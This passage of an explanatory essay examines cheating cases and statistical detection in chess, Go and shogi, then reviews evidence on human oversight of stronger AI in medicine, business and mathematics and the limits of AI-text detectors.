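At the hearing, Regan testified about Rausis's games from October 2014 to April 2019 (FIDE Ethics Commission, *Ethics Commission convenes in Lausanne, Switzerland*). But the commission convicted Rausis "on the basis of his own version", according to FIDE. He confessed to using his phone on three occasions and to arranging the result of a game on another. His ban was twice as long as Nigalidze's because he had admitted several offences.

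### A confession without a high z-score

Shevchenko, a 22-year-old among the world's top 100 players, played in the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 6/2024* describes how the arbiters identified him. His opponents in the first two rounds, Bassem Amin and Francisco Vallejo Pons, complained that he often left for the toilet. On the day of the second round, a phone turned up in a toilet with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it because it was there for a guest. The chief arbiter locked the room and waited. Shevchenko tried the locked door but did not use another toilet that was open.

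He admitted using the phone to open Lichess during his game against Vallejo Pons, but denied that he had consulted an engine or that the phone had affected the result. Regan's tests could not establish whether he had used an engine. The commission applied the thresholds of the time, a z-score of 4.5 for proof from statistics alone and 2.5 with other evidence. Analysis with one engine gave a score above 2.5, but analysis with newer engines did not.

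FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating and brought the case, later pointed out that three of eight tests reached 2.5 on the Vallejo Pons game alone. It conceded that it could not pick out that game and ignore the rest. An honest player could have up to a one in twenty chance of reaching 2.5 in at least one of eight tests, so the result is not strong evidence, even though it fits the confession.

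The first panel concluded that Shevchenko had attempted to cheat but that nobody had proved he succeeded. It banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. Both sides appealed. The appeal panel rejected the distinction between attempting and succeeding, according to the final ruling reproduced in Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025). FIDE's code forbids attempting to use a device as well as using one, and Shevchenko had written that he went to the toilet several times and used the phone, stopping at about move 30. The panel confirmed the ban and revoked his title. He was only the fourth player to lose the title, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026.

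The Fair Play Commission treated attempts as cheating because players caught with a device can claim they never used it, and officials can rarely prove otherwise. A rule against possession avoids this problem, but it also means that some players are convicted with little evidence of how much help they received.

Small amounts of help may leave no trace in the moves. The FIDE Ethics Commission (2020) reviewed the case of a junior who had looked at his phone twice before move 14 of a game at the 2018 European youth championship to check the opening variation he had played. The Austrian federation suspended him for about eight months. Regan's screening test starts at move 9, so there would have been very little evidence for it to analyze.

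Statistics mattered more in the 2015 and 2016 cases of two amateurs, Ivan Tetimov and Arcangelo Ricciardi, whom FIDE banned for two years each. These appear to be the two cases in which the Ethics Commission called Regan's evidence decisive. Both cases also involved other evidence. Officials had found a small camera in a pendant around Ricciardi's neck, and in Tetimov's case the commission held that pieces of circumstantial evidence could together be sufficient. No conviction described here rested only on a z-score, although FIDE's rules now allow that.

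### Two cases in Go

The Korean professional Kim Eun-ji was 13 when she beat Lee Yeong-ku, a much stronger player, in an online tournament in 2020. Her moves closely resembled those of an AI program. When questioned, she admitted using one, and the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year. She has since become one of the strongest women in the game.

Metta, an Italian amateur, denied similar suspicions about an online game in the European team league. Officials compared a hundred of his moves with the choices of Leela, a Go program distinct from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Of those moves, 98% were among Leela's top three choices, a higher share than in his in-person games, and the officials ruled that he had cheated. An appeals panel overturned the decision in 2018 for lack of proof.

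Counting three choices instead of one makes agreement much more likely, and nobody had established how often an honest player of Metta's strength would reach 98% in such positions. The case against Kim began with similar evidence and ended differently mainly because she confessed.

### The suspension of Hiroyuki Miura

In autumn 2016 the shogi professional Hiroyuki Miura was about to challenge Akira Watanabe for the Ryuo title, the richest in the game. Several colleagues suspected him of consulting a program on his phone. They said he often left the room during his opponents' turns and that some of his moves matched a program's choices. Watanabe and others reported the suspicions to the Japan Shogi Association.

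Miura denied cheating. On 12 October, three days before the match was due to start, the association suspended him until the end of the year, officially because he had said he would take leave and then failed to submit the request. Tadahisa Maruyama, whom Miura had beaten to qualify, took his place, and Watanabe kept the title.

An independent committee of lawyers, led by a former prosecutor-general of Japan, cleared Miura in December. It examined his phones and computers and found no sign that he had used them to cheat. How often his moves matched the program's was not unusual for a leading professional, and the rate varied between analyses. One opponent had reported that Miura was away for about half an hour at an important point in a July game, but video showed no such absence.

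The committee nevertheless considered the suspension unavoidable because the match was so near and the suspicions were already spreading. The association's president, Koji Tanigawa, resigned in January 2017, and members voted three other directors out in February. The association later agreed to compensate Miura but could not restore his chance to play in the title match.

Miura's accusers cited his absences from the board, the same kind of behaviour that exposed Nigalidze. A complaint about such absences is a good reason for a search but poor evidence without one. Petrosian complained about Nigalidze during the game, when the arbiters could still search the cubicle. Miura's colleagues raised their main suspicions weeks or months afterwards, when officials had only memories, moves and video to go on.

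### Carlsen's accusation against Niemann

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. Two weeks later they met in an online event, where Carlsen resigned after one move. Chessdom's *FIDE Fair Play Commission forwards their report on the Carlsen-Niemann case* quotes his subsequent public statement that he believed Niemann had cheated "more and more recently than he has publicly admitted". Carlsen also found Niemann's progress unusual and thought he had not seemed tense during their Sinquefield Cup game.

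Niemann's win over Carlsen was weak evidence of cheating, and his seeming relaxed was even weaker evidence. Carlsen's rating was 173 points higher, which gives Niemann an expected score of about 27%. Most of that would normally come from draws, but he could still be expected to win occasionally.

Niemann had already admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16. In October, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money and some as late as 2020. This contradicted his account of how much he had cheated. But the company said it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found nothing outside the normal range.

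These findings are compatible. A player who used an engine online at 16 or 17 may never have used one at a tournament, where cheating is harder and more likely to be caught. An admitted history of cheating makes a later suspicion more plausible, but it can't show that any particular game was dishonest. Regan's results also don't rule out help on one or two moves.

FIDE first criticised Carlsen's conduct while saying it shared his "deep concerns" about cheating, according to ABC 17 News' *FIDE reprimands Magnus Carlsen for quitting match after one move*. It issued its disciplinary ruling in December 2023. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* says that Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report made Carlsen's belief reasonable. The commission cleared Carlsen of three of the four charges, according to TarjeiJS's *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*.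 It fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, because he should have complained confidentially to the organisers instead.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott, according to Fragaki's *Magnus Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k*. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed the boycott claim and declined to hear the state-law claims. The parties settled that August. Chess.com readmitted Niemann, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in person. No court ruled on whether the accusation was true or defamatory.

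### Kramnik's accusations

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, began publishing statistics about online players in 2023. He pointed to accuracy scores, performance ratings and long runs of good results, often naming the players and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. His targets included the American grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. According to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, they also included children as young as ten.

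The Fair Play Commission asked three specialists to examine the claims: Regan, the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon, and the ratings statistician Jeff Sonas. It also considered earlier work by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises their findings. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found streaks consistent with ordinary variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's games from Titled Tuesday, the site's weekly blitz event. Kramnik replied that the specialists had misunderstood him, saying he looked for "overperforming streaks" and not simply runs of wins.

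Either kind of streak is less surprising than it looks when a player has played thousands of games. Suppose someone wins 85% of their games and each result is independent of the others. Their chance of winning the next 45 games is about 1 in 1,500, but over 30,000 games they should have about three such streaks. An analyst who picks out the longest streak and ignores the other games will make honest results look almost impossible. Strong online players can also face a series of much weaker opponents, which makes long streaks more common.

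Kramnik's accusations did serious harm, whether or not he intended it. Navara told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts and had lost 68 rating points. Friends of Naroditsky said he became obsessed with proving his innocence. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without attributing it to the accusations, and Kramnik denies any connection.

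FIDE's management filed a complaint the following month, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. Kramnik argued that he had only published data and asked for investigations, that some of his posts were ironic, and that he was responding to insults. He said FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate. He also sued Navara, Chess.com and Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

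On 3 July 2026 a three-member panel found him guilty on eight of eleven charges. It banned him for two years, suspended the second year, and ordered twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a fine of €25,000. All three members agreed on the ban and on two of the charges, cyberbullying and failing to act as a role model. The panel's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the others, including reckless accusation of cheating.

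The panel did not rule that Kramnik's method was wrong. He had never fully disclosed it and had refused to answer the investigators' questions, so the specialists had only fragments to assess. The majority held that this did not matter for the accusations, because an accuser needs adequate grounds about the particular player, and an unvalidated method does not provide them. They also held that someone can accuse a player of cheating without saying so outright.

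Arfa argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. He compared Kramnik's case to Carlsen's, in which FIDE accepted that suspicion could be reasonable even though an investigation found no cheating. He also cited other leading players who distrusted Titled Tuesday or Naroditsky. But Kramnik had nothing comparable to the confession Carlsen could point to from the player he suspected. The other players' opinions add little unless they had evidence of their own, since suspicion can spread through a small professional community without anyone checking it.

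Arfa's concern about defining an accusation too broadly is still partly justified, because outsiders need to be able to discuss suspicious data. The panel made a workable distinction when it noted that nobody who runs an established detection system publishes its figures on named individuals. Someone who finds an anomaly can report the player's name in confidence and publish the method for others to test.

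FIDE could have acted earlier. The panel observed that the complaint concerned events from 2023 and 2024 and appeared to have been prompted by distress over Naroditsky's death. Meanwhile, the players had to defend themselves in public against claims that no official body had examined.

Kramnik rejected the decision and said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. He also said in September that he had sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

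### Precautions at tournaments

FIDE's rules forbid players to have an electronic device in the playing venue without the arbiter's approval, and a player found with one normally loses the game. Organisers may let players keep a device in a bag if it is completely switched off. Arbiters can search bags and clothing, and refusing to cooperate is itself an offence. FIDE banned the amateur Stephen Docx for a year for refusing a scan, without finding that he had cheated.

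Each precaution addresses only some methods of cheating. A metal detector at the entrance can find a phone in a pocket, but not one that somebody hid in the toilets earlier. Arbiters therefore need to inspect the toilets and watch who uses them, which is how they caught Nigalidze and Shevchenko. A radio scanner can detect a device that is transmitting, but an engine can run on a phone in flight mode.

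Delaying the broadcast of the moves makes it harder for someone outside the venue to help a player cheat. After Carlsen's withdrawal, the organisers of the Sinquefield Cup introduced a 15-minute delay. Marzolo would have struggled to help Feller with this delay, because Feller would have had to wait 15 minutes for advice on every move. A delay doesn't stop a player from entering the position into a phone, or an accomplice in the hall from sending the moves out. It also prevents spectators from following the game live, so organisers have a reason to keep it short.

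During the Miura affair, the shogi association banned players from carrying phones or leaving the building during games. Such rules also protect honest players. If Miura had handed in his phone before each game, his absences would have been far less suspicious.

Penalties can deter cheating only if players think officials might catch them. FIDE's code allows bans from one month to 15 years, and for life in exceptional cases. In practice, a grandmaster can expect a ban of about three years and the loss of the title for a first offence. This is much harsher for a professional than for an amateur, who may have neither a title nor an income from chess.

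If players feared a ban whenever they made an unfounded accusation, fewer would report their suspicions, and opponents' complaints helped to expose both Nigalidze and Shevchenko. FIDE tries to avoid this by keeping complaints confidential and requiring reasonable grounds instead of proof. Petrosian's complaint would have met that standard even if the cubicle had been empty.

### Cases that never became known

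The known cases don't show how common cheating is, because they include only players who were caught. There would be five convictions if 100 players cheated and officials caught one in 20, but also if ten cheated and officials caught half. Telling these situations apart requires an independent estimate of how many cheats escape.

Rausis's confession shows that officials miss some cheating. He admitted using his phone at two events before Strasbourg, which nobody had proved at the time. If officials detect one use in 20, a player who cheats in one game has a 95% chance of escaping detection, while a player who cheats in ten has a 60% chance of escaping every time. The people caught will therefore tend to be those who cheat repeatedly.

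Cheats who are caught will tend to be the careless ones. All four chess players in the table were exposed by a message or device that somebody found by chance or could find by searching a toilet. Arbiters may have learned to look in toilets, while players with a better hiding place or a discreet accomplice remain unknown, so these cases don't show that most cheats hide phones in toilets.

False accusations are just as hard to count. The cases of Miura, Niemann and Naroditsky became known because they or their accusers were famous. FIDE handles complaints in confidence, so no list will include the players it clears or those who accept a punishment without contesting it. An exoneration may also mean only that the evidence was insufficient, as in Metta's case, whereas Miura's investigators could check and refute a central claim against him. The ratio of known false accusations to known convictions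 is therefore a very poor measure of how often officials or players are mistaken.

Searching a random sample of players and toilets at every event would give a better estimate of how common cheating is, because the results would not depend on who had attracted suspicion. Searches could still miss devices, and at the low rates Regan estimates for in-person chess, organisers would need many thousands of searches to find even a few cheats.

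## Human oversight of stronger AI outside games

Chess tournaments seldom tested synergy directly, but researchers in other fields have run many controlled experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that combined humans and AI, from January 2020 to June 2023. In most of them, people chose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

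The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.64, a clear augmentation, but scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The table shows how this second difference, called synergy, varied.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
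|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other open content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from them. But the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

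One group of researchers tested people on two tasks, using the same interface, the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above what people or the AI achieved alone.

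The person made the final decision in both tasks, but was a better judge than the AI only with birds, and a worse one with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human-engine teams in chess failed because the weaker partner chose the move.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average. The analysis also groups the experiments by whether the person or the AI was stronger, not by how much, so its averages can't test the override condition's prediction that a person can still help an AI that is only slightly better.

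### Teams that beat both partners

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a business game. Sixty-nine people took part, and most of them managed the stock of three products in turn. In each period they ordered goods before knowing the demand, earned a margin on what they sold and paid to store the rest. A standard formula generated a suggestion for each order, which a language model could revise.

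People who saw only the formula's suggestion scored 0.466 on average, and the language model alone scored 0.482. People who read the model's recommendation and reasoning before placing their own order scored 0.534, 10.2% above the better baseline. The comparison was demanding because even the "human alone" group had the formula.

The players' contribution was clearest in a game where some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost goods as in transit, so its orders were too small. The model did not always detect the losses, and people then ordered more than it recommended.

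A higher average doesn't prove that anyone did better with the model than both they and the model would have done alone. Weak players might have copied the model while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how far people exceeded the better of their own solo score and the model's. The average gain was 0.048 in one game, but −0.012 and 0.022 in the other two, neither of which differed significantly from zero. They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the game, gained something. Some of those gains may be luck, because even people who changed the model's orders at random would sometimes beat it.

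In another version of the game, the model placed the orders and people could only advise it every four periods. The score was 0.464, no better than the model's score without advice. Letting the model make the final decision therefore didn't preserve the benefit of human input, at least when people advised it this way.

The two partners were almost equally good at this game, and synergy should be easiest to achieve when partners have similar skill. Baek and colleagues used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash in their wider tests, and a stronger model might detect the lost orders without help. Repeating the game with the same kind of players and better models would show whether the 10% gain lasts.

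Groups of people and AI models can also make more accurate judgments without anyone having to decide whom to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combined answers from several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because the people and the models made different errors that partly cancelled out. This is good evidence of complementarity, but it supports pooling independent opinions rather than having one doctor review an AI's answer.

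Writing may be another exception. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings for doctor-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for doctors' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI texts. A doctor can correct one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, which is not possible when choosing between two diagnoses.

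### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In most recent trials, doctors using AI did better than doctors without it, but not better than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, however, doctors with ordinary reference material had a median score of 74% on written cases, and giving doctors GPT-4 as well did not significantly raise their scores. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. The 70 doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

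The difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either. The design also failed to keep the two opinions independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI had probably picked up the doctor's ideas, which makes its agreement less useful as a check.

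Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what doctors thought before and after they saw an AI's answer. Forty-six doctors made 736 decisions on skin conditions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

By the same counts, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong in 48 decisions, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. In another 171, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the doctor ended with the right answer in only 110. By not following the AI, the doctors kept 31 right answers but missed 61. Like the radiologists reading knee scans, they overrode the AI too often given how accurate it was.

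A larger study, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, found the same problem. An AI outperformed about four-fifths of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but its advice did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. Reviews of the clinical literature are less uniform but point the same way. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

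These studies scored answers and did not measure patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an AI assistant and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* points out that the assistant improved the clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans, so better scores on a task may not lead to better care. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' involvement improved care.

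### Does the lesson of chess generalise?

Kasparov concluded from the 2005 freestyle tournament that a good process could make up for a player's weakness. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen applied the idea to work in general, predicting that people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reposted a comment in which the writer Gwern Branwen called this kind of reassurance "very irresponsible". Branwen argued that engines were obviously going to keep improving, so the human would soon be "a net liability". By Branwen's estimate, useful teams lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

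Kasparov's argument holds only if engines keep making errors that a person can find and correct. They made such errors in 2005, but one tournament could not show that they would continue to. Cowen's prediction about earnings doesn't depend on people correcting the AI. A worker who becomes far more productive with AI may prosper even if the AI would do better alone, but only while the employer still needs a person in the job.

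Branwen was right that engines would improve, and a decade roughly fits the tournament record. But a stronger machine doesn't automatically make its human partner a liability. Someone who never overrides it does no harm beyond the time and wages spent, and someone who intervenes only in a known type of failure, such as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, can still help. People become a liability when they object as often as before to a machine that is now usually right. The doctors in Chanda's study did this, although nobody had told them how accurate the AI was.

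Another LessWrong member objected that games with limited options and full information reveal little about "the whole range of human endeavours". Branwen replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from such games when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't support Branwen's own pessimistic generalisation, which is just as weak if chess is a poor guide to other work.

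Not all the differences between games and other work favour the human. A doctor's extra knowledge of a patient is less useful if the AI receives the full record or questions the patient itself. Feedback is also poorer outside games, since a manager who rejects an AI's choice of job applicant never sees how that person would have performed. People may therefore be worse at learning when to override the AI than they were in chess.

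In experiments outside games, teams of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, which supports Branwen on one important point. But about 85% of the results Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from choices between fixed options, so those tasks resembled games in having a definite answer. Stock control and medical writing are somewhat more open, and teams did better there than either the people or the AI alone. The AI wasn't clearly better than the people in either case, so these successes don't show that people can improve a much stronger system's results at open work.

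The dispute has since reached medicine. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, asking doctors to correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

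Their conclusion is reasonable for the arrangement most researchers have tested, in which a doctor reconsiders the whole case and then picks an answer. It is much less certain if doctors handle only the kinds of case where they are known to do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average synergy in those was +0.22, but the estimate was far too uncertain to tell whether the true effect was positive.

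In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. This is a claim about what patients want, so it could be true even if the language model made fewer mistakes.

### Reasons for human authority that don't depend on accuracy

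A patient may prefer six months at home to a year in hospital. An AI could predict the results of both treatments better than any doctor, but the patient would still have to decide which result to aim for. The patient's right to refuse the longer treatment does not depend on medical skill, and refusing does not count as a failed override of the AI, even if most people would have accepted the treatment.

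Stopping a system also takes less skill than improving its decisions. Suppose an AI judges loan applications better than any bank employee, until a data fault makes it reject everyone from one town. An employee who couldn't improve a single ordinary decision might still notice the pattern and switch the system off. If such a fault does a thousand times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping does less harm on average than letting the system run, even when only one stop in 500 is justified. But the employee needs to see the overall pattern, because each rejection may look reasonable by itself.

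Someone must also be responsible when a system causes harm. The medical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and that American health care has no payment category for treatment without a clinician. These rules can change, and a hospital or manufacturer could accept liability without requiring a doctor to approve every decision. Holding a person responsible for a system's errors is fair only if they had a realistic chance to prevent them.

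Average accuracy can also hide harm for which someone should be accountable. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team may beat both partners overall while making more errors about one group of people. The team may also still be bad at the task if both partners were very bad at it. Deciding whether a system is good enough to use, and who may bear its errors, is a separate job from making its predictions more accurate.

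### When authority becomes a formality

These powers become a formality if the supervisor can't tell good advice from bad and so approves almost everything or objects more or less at random.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, is one way this happens. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors could read passages that the AI cited to support its answer. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right gave up their answer in 2 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 15 of 23 if they thought one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Showing people evidence to help them check an answer may make them less likely to check it.

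Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer may have made the same mistake independently, so agreement alone doesn't show automation bias. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran their AI in the background when doctors couldn't see it. In cases where the AI was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 39% of the time when they couldn't see it and 56% when they could. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 56%, though with only 13 doctors it was not statistically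 significant.

Doctors can rely both too much and too little on the same AI system. In Chanda's study, they wrongly deferred to the AI in 17 decisions and failed to benefit from its correct answer in 61. A general warning to trust AI less might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Supervisors lack a way to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to supervise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.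 If it explains some of it, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will still be able to catch the AI's errors after several years of working with it.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act addresses some of these problems. It requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Supervisors must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must also be provided to users in a form that lets supervisors "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias.

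The stated aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a supervisor could satisfy the article without raising the system's average accuracy. But the article sets no test for whether oversight is effective, and it requires these measures only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate". A company might warn its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and never find out whether anyone catches an error. A warning alone may do little. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy even though the doctors had been trained in AI literacy.

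For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The safeguard is stronger if each person compares the images before seeing the AI's answer, because if both see it first, they may make the same mistake.

Organisations could measure oversight directly by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and recording how many the supervisors catch. They would also have to count how many correct recommendations the supervisors reject, because a supervisor who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

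### Checking mathematics that people could not have written

Supervising a stronger system is easier when people can check its work without repeating it. Mathematicians have had to do such checking on a large scale since October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an AI model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checkable proofs, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with such proofs.

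Lean is a proof checker. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A missing case or a wrong sign makes the check fail. The checker applies the same rules whether a student or an AI wrote the proof, so people can accept a result they could not have found and may not yet understand. They don't have to weigh their own opinion against the AI's, the way the doctors had to.

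The roughly 400 manuscripts without such proofs still needed human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 over a sign error a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Even with a checked proof, people still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what they think it does. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any even number is the sum of one and another odd number. The proof would be correct, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes expertise, but usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

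People also have to judge what a result is worth and whose work it uses. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof, checked by the software Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit, which Lean can't check.

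People can come to understand a result after a proof checker has confirmed it. OpenAI released a checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Few other professions can specify in advance exactly what conditions a correct answer must meet. A hospital could use a program to check that a prescribed dose is below a set limit, but the program could not check that the patient would choose that treatment.

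## Finding undisclosed AI help outside games

Teachers, journal editors and employers often want to know whether a person did their work without AI. Many use detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. FIDE's statistical test does a similar job for chess moves, but it relies on conditions that rarely exist together outside games.

### Conditions that chess provides

| Condition in chess | Essay | Peer review | Job interview | Remote exam |
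|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known options at each decision | No | Only for the score | Only for set problems | Yes, if multiple choice |
| A reference program close to the one used | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly | Yes, but good students give the same answers |
| A long record of unaided work | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| A controlled room | Only if written in class | No | Only in person | Partly |
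| A clear rule | Often not | Depends on the venue | Often not | Usually |

Regan's model works because a chess position offers only a few dozen legal moves. A writer chooses each word from thousands, and several may do equally well. The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, and treat predictable text as AI-written. They make no allowance for stock phrases that almost any academic would use, which are the written equivalent of forced moves. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The four that relied on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly all the manuscripts.

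Like chess, a multiple-choice exam has known options, but a well-prepared student and an AI will both pick the right answers. Only shared wrong answers would be suspicious. Matching the engine in chess is more informative because even the best players often choose a different move.

Investigators can give a chess engine the same position the player faced, but they usually don't know what prompt a writer used, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried the nearest equivalent for peer review by having AI models review the same paper and measuring how closely a suspect review resembled the results. Many reviews written by a person and only polished by AI scored the same as reviews written entirely by AI.

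A teacher may have a few earlier essays by a student, but they are a poor baseline if the student used AI for those too. A student who improves quickly may also look suspicious, like an underrated junior in chess. An employer usually has nothing comparable to a chess rating.

Most people write essays and reviews at home, where nobody can search them for devices. Software can record the screen and camera during a remote exam or video interview, but it may miss a second device outside the camera's view. Interviewers can at least ask candidates to explain an answer or adapt it to a new problem.

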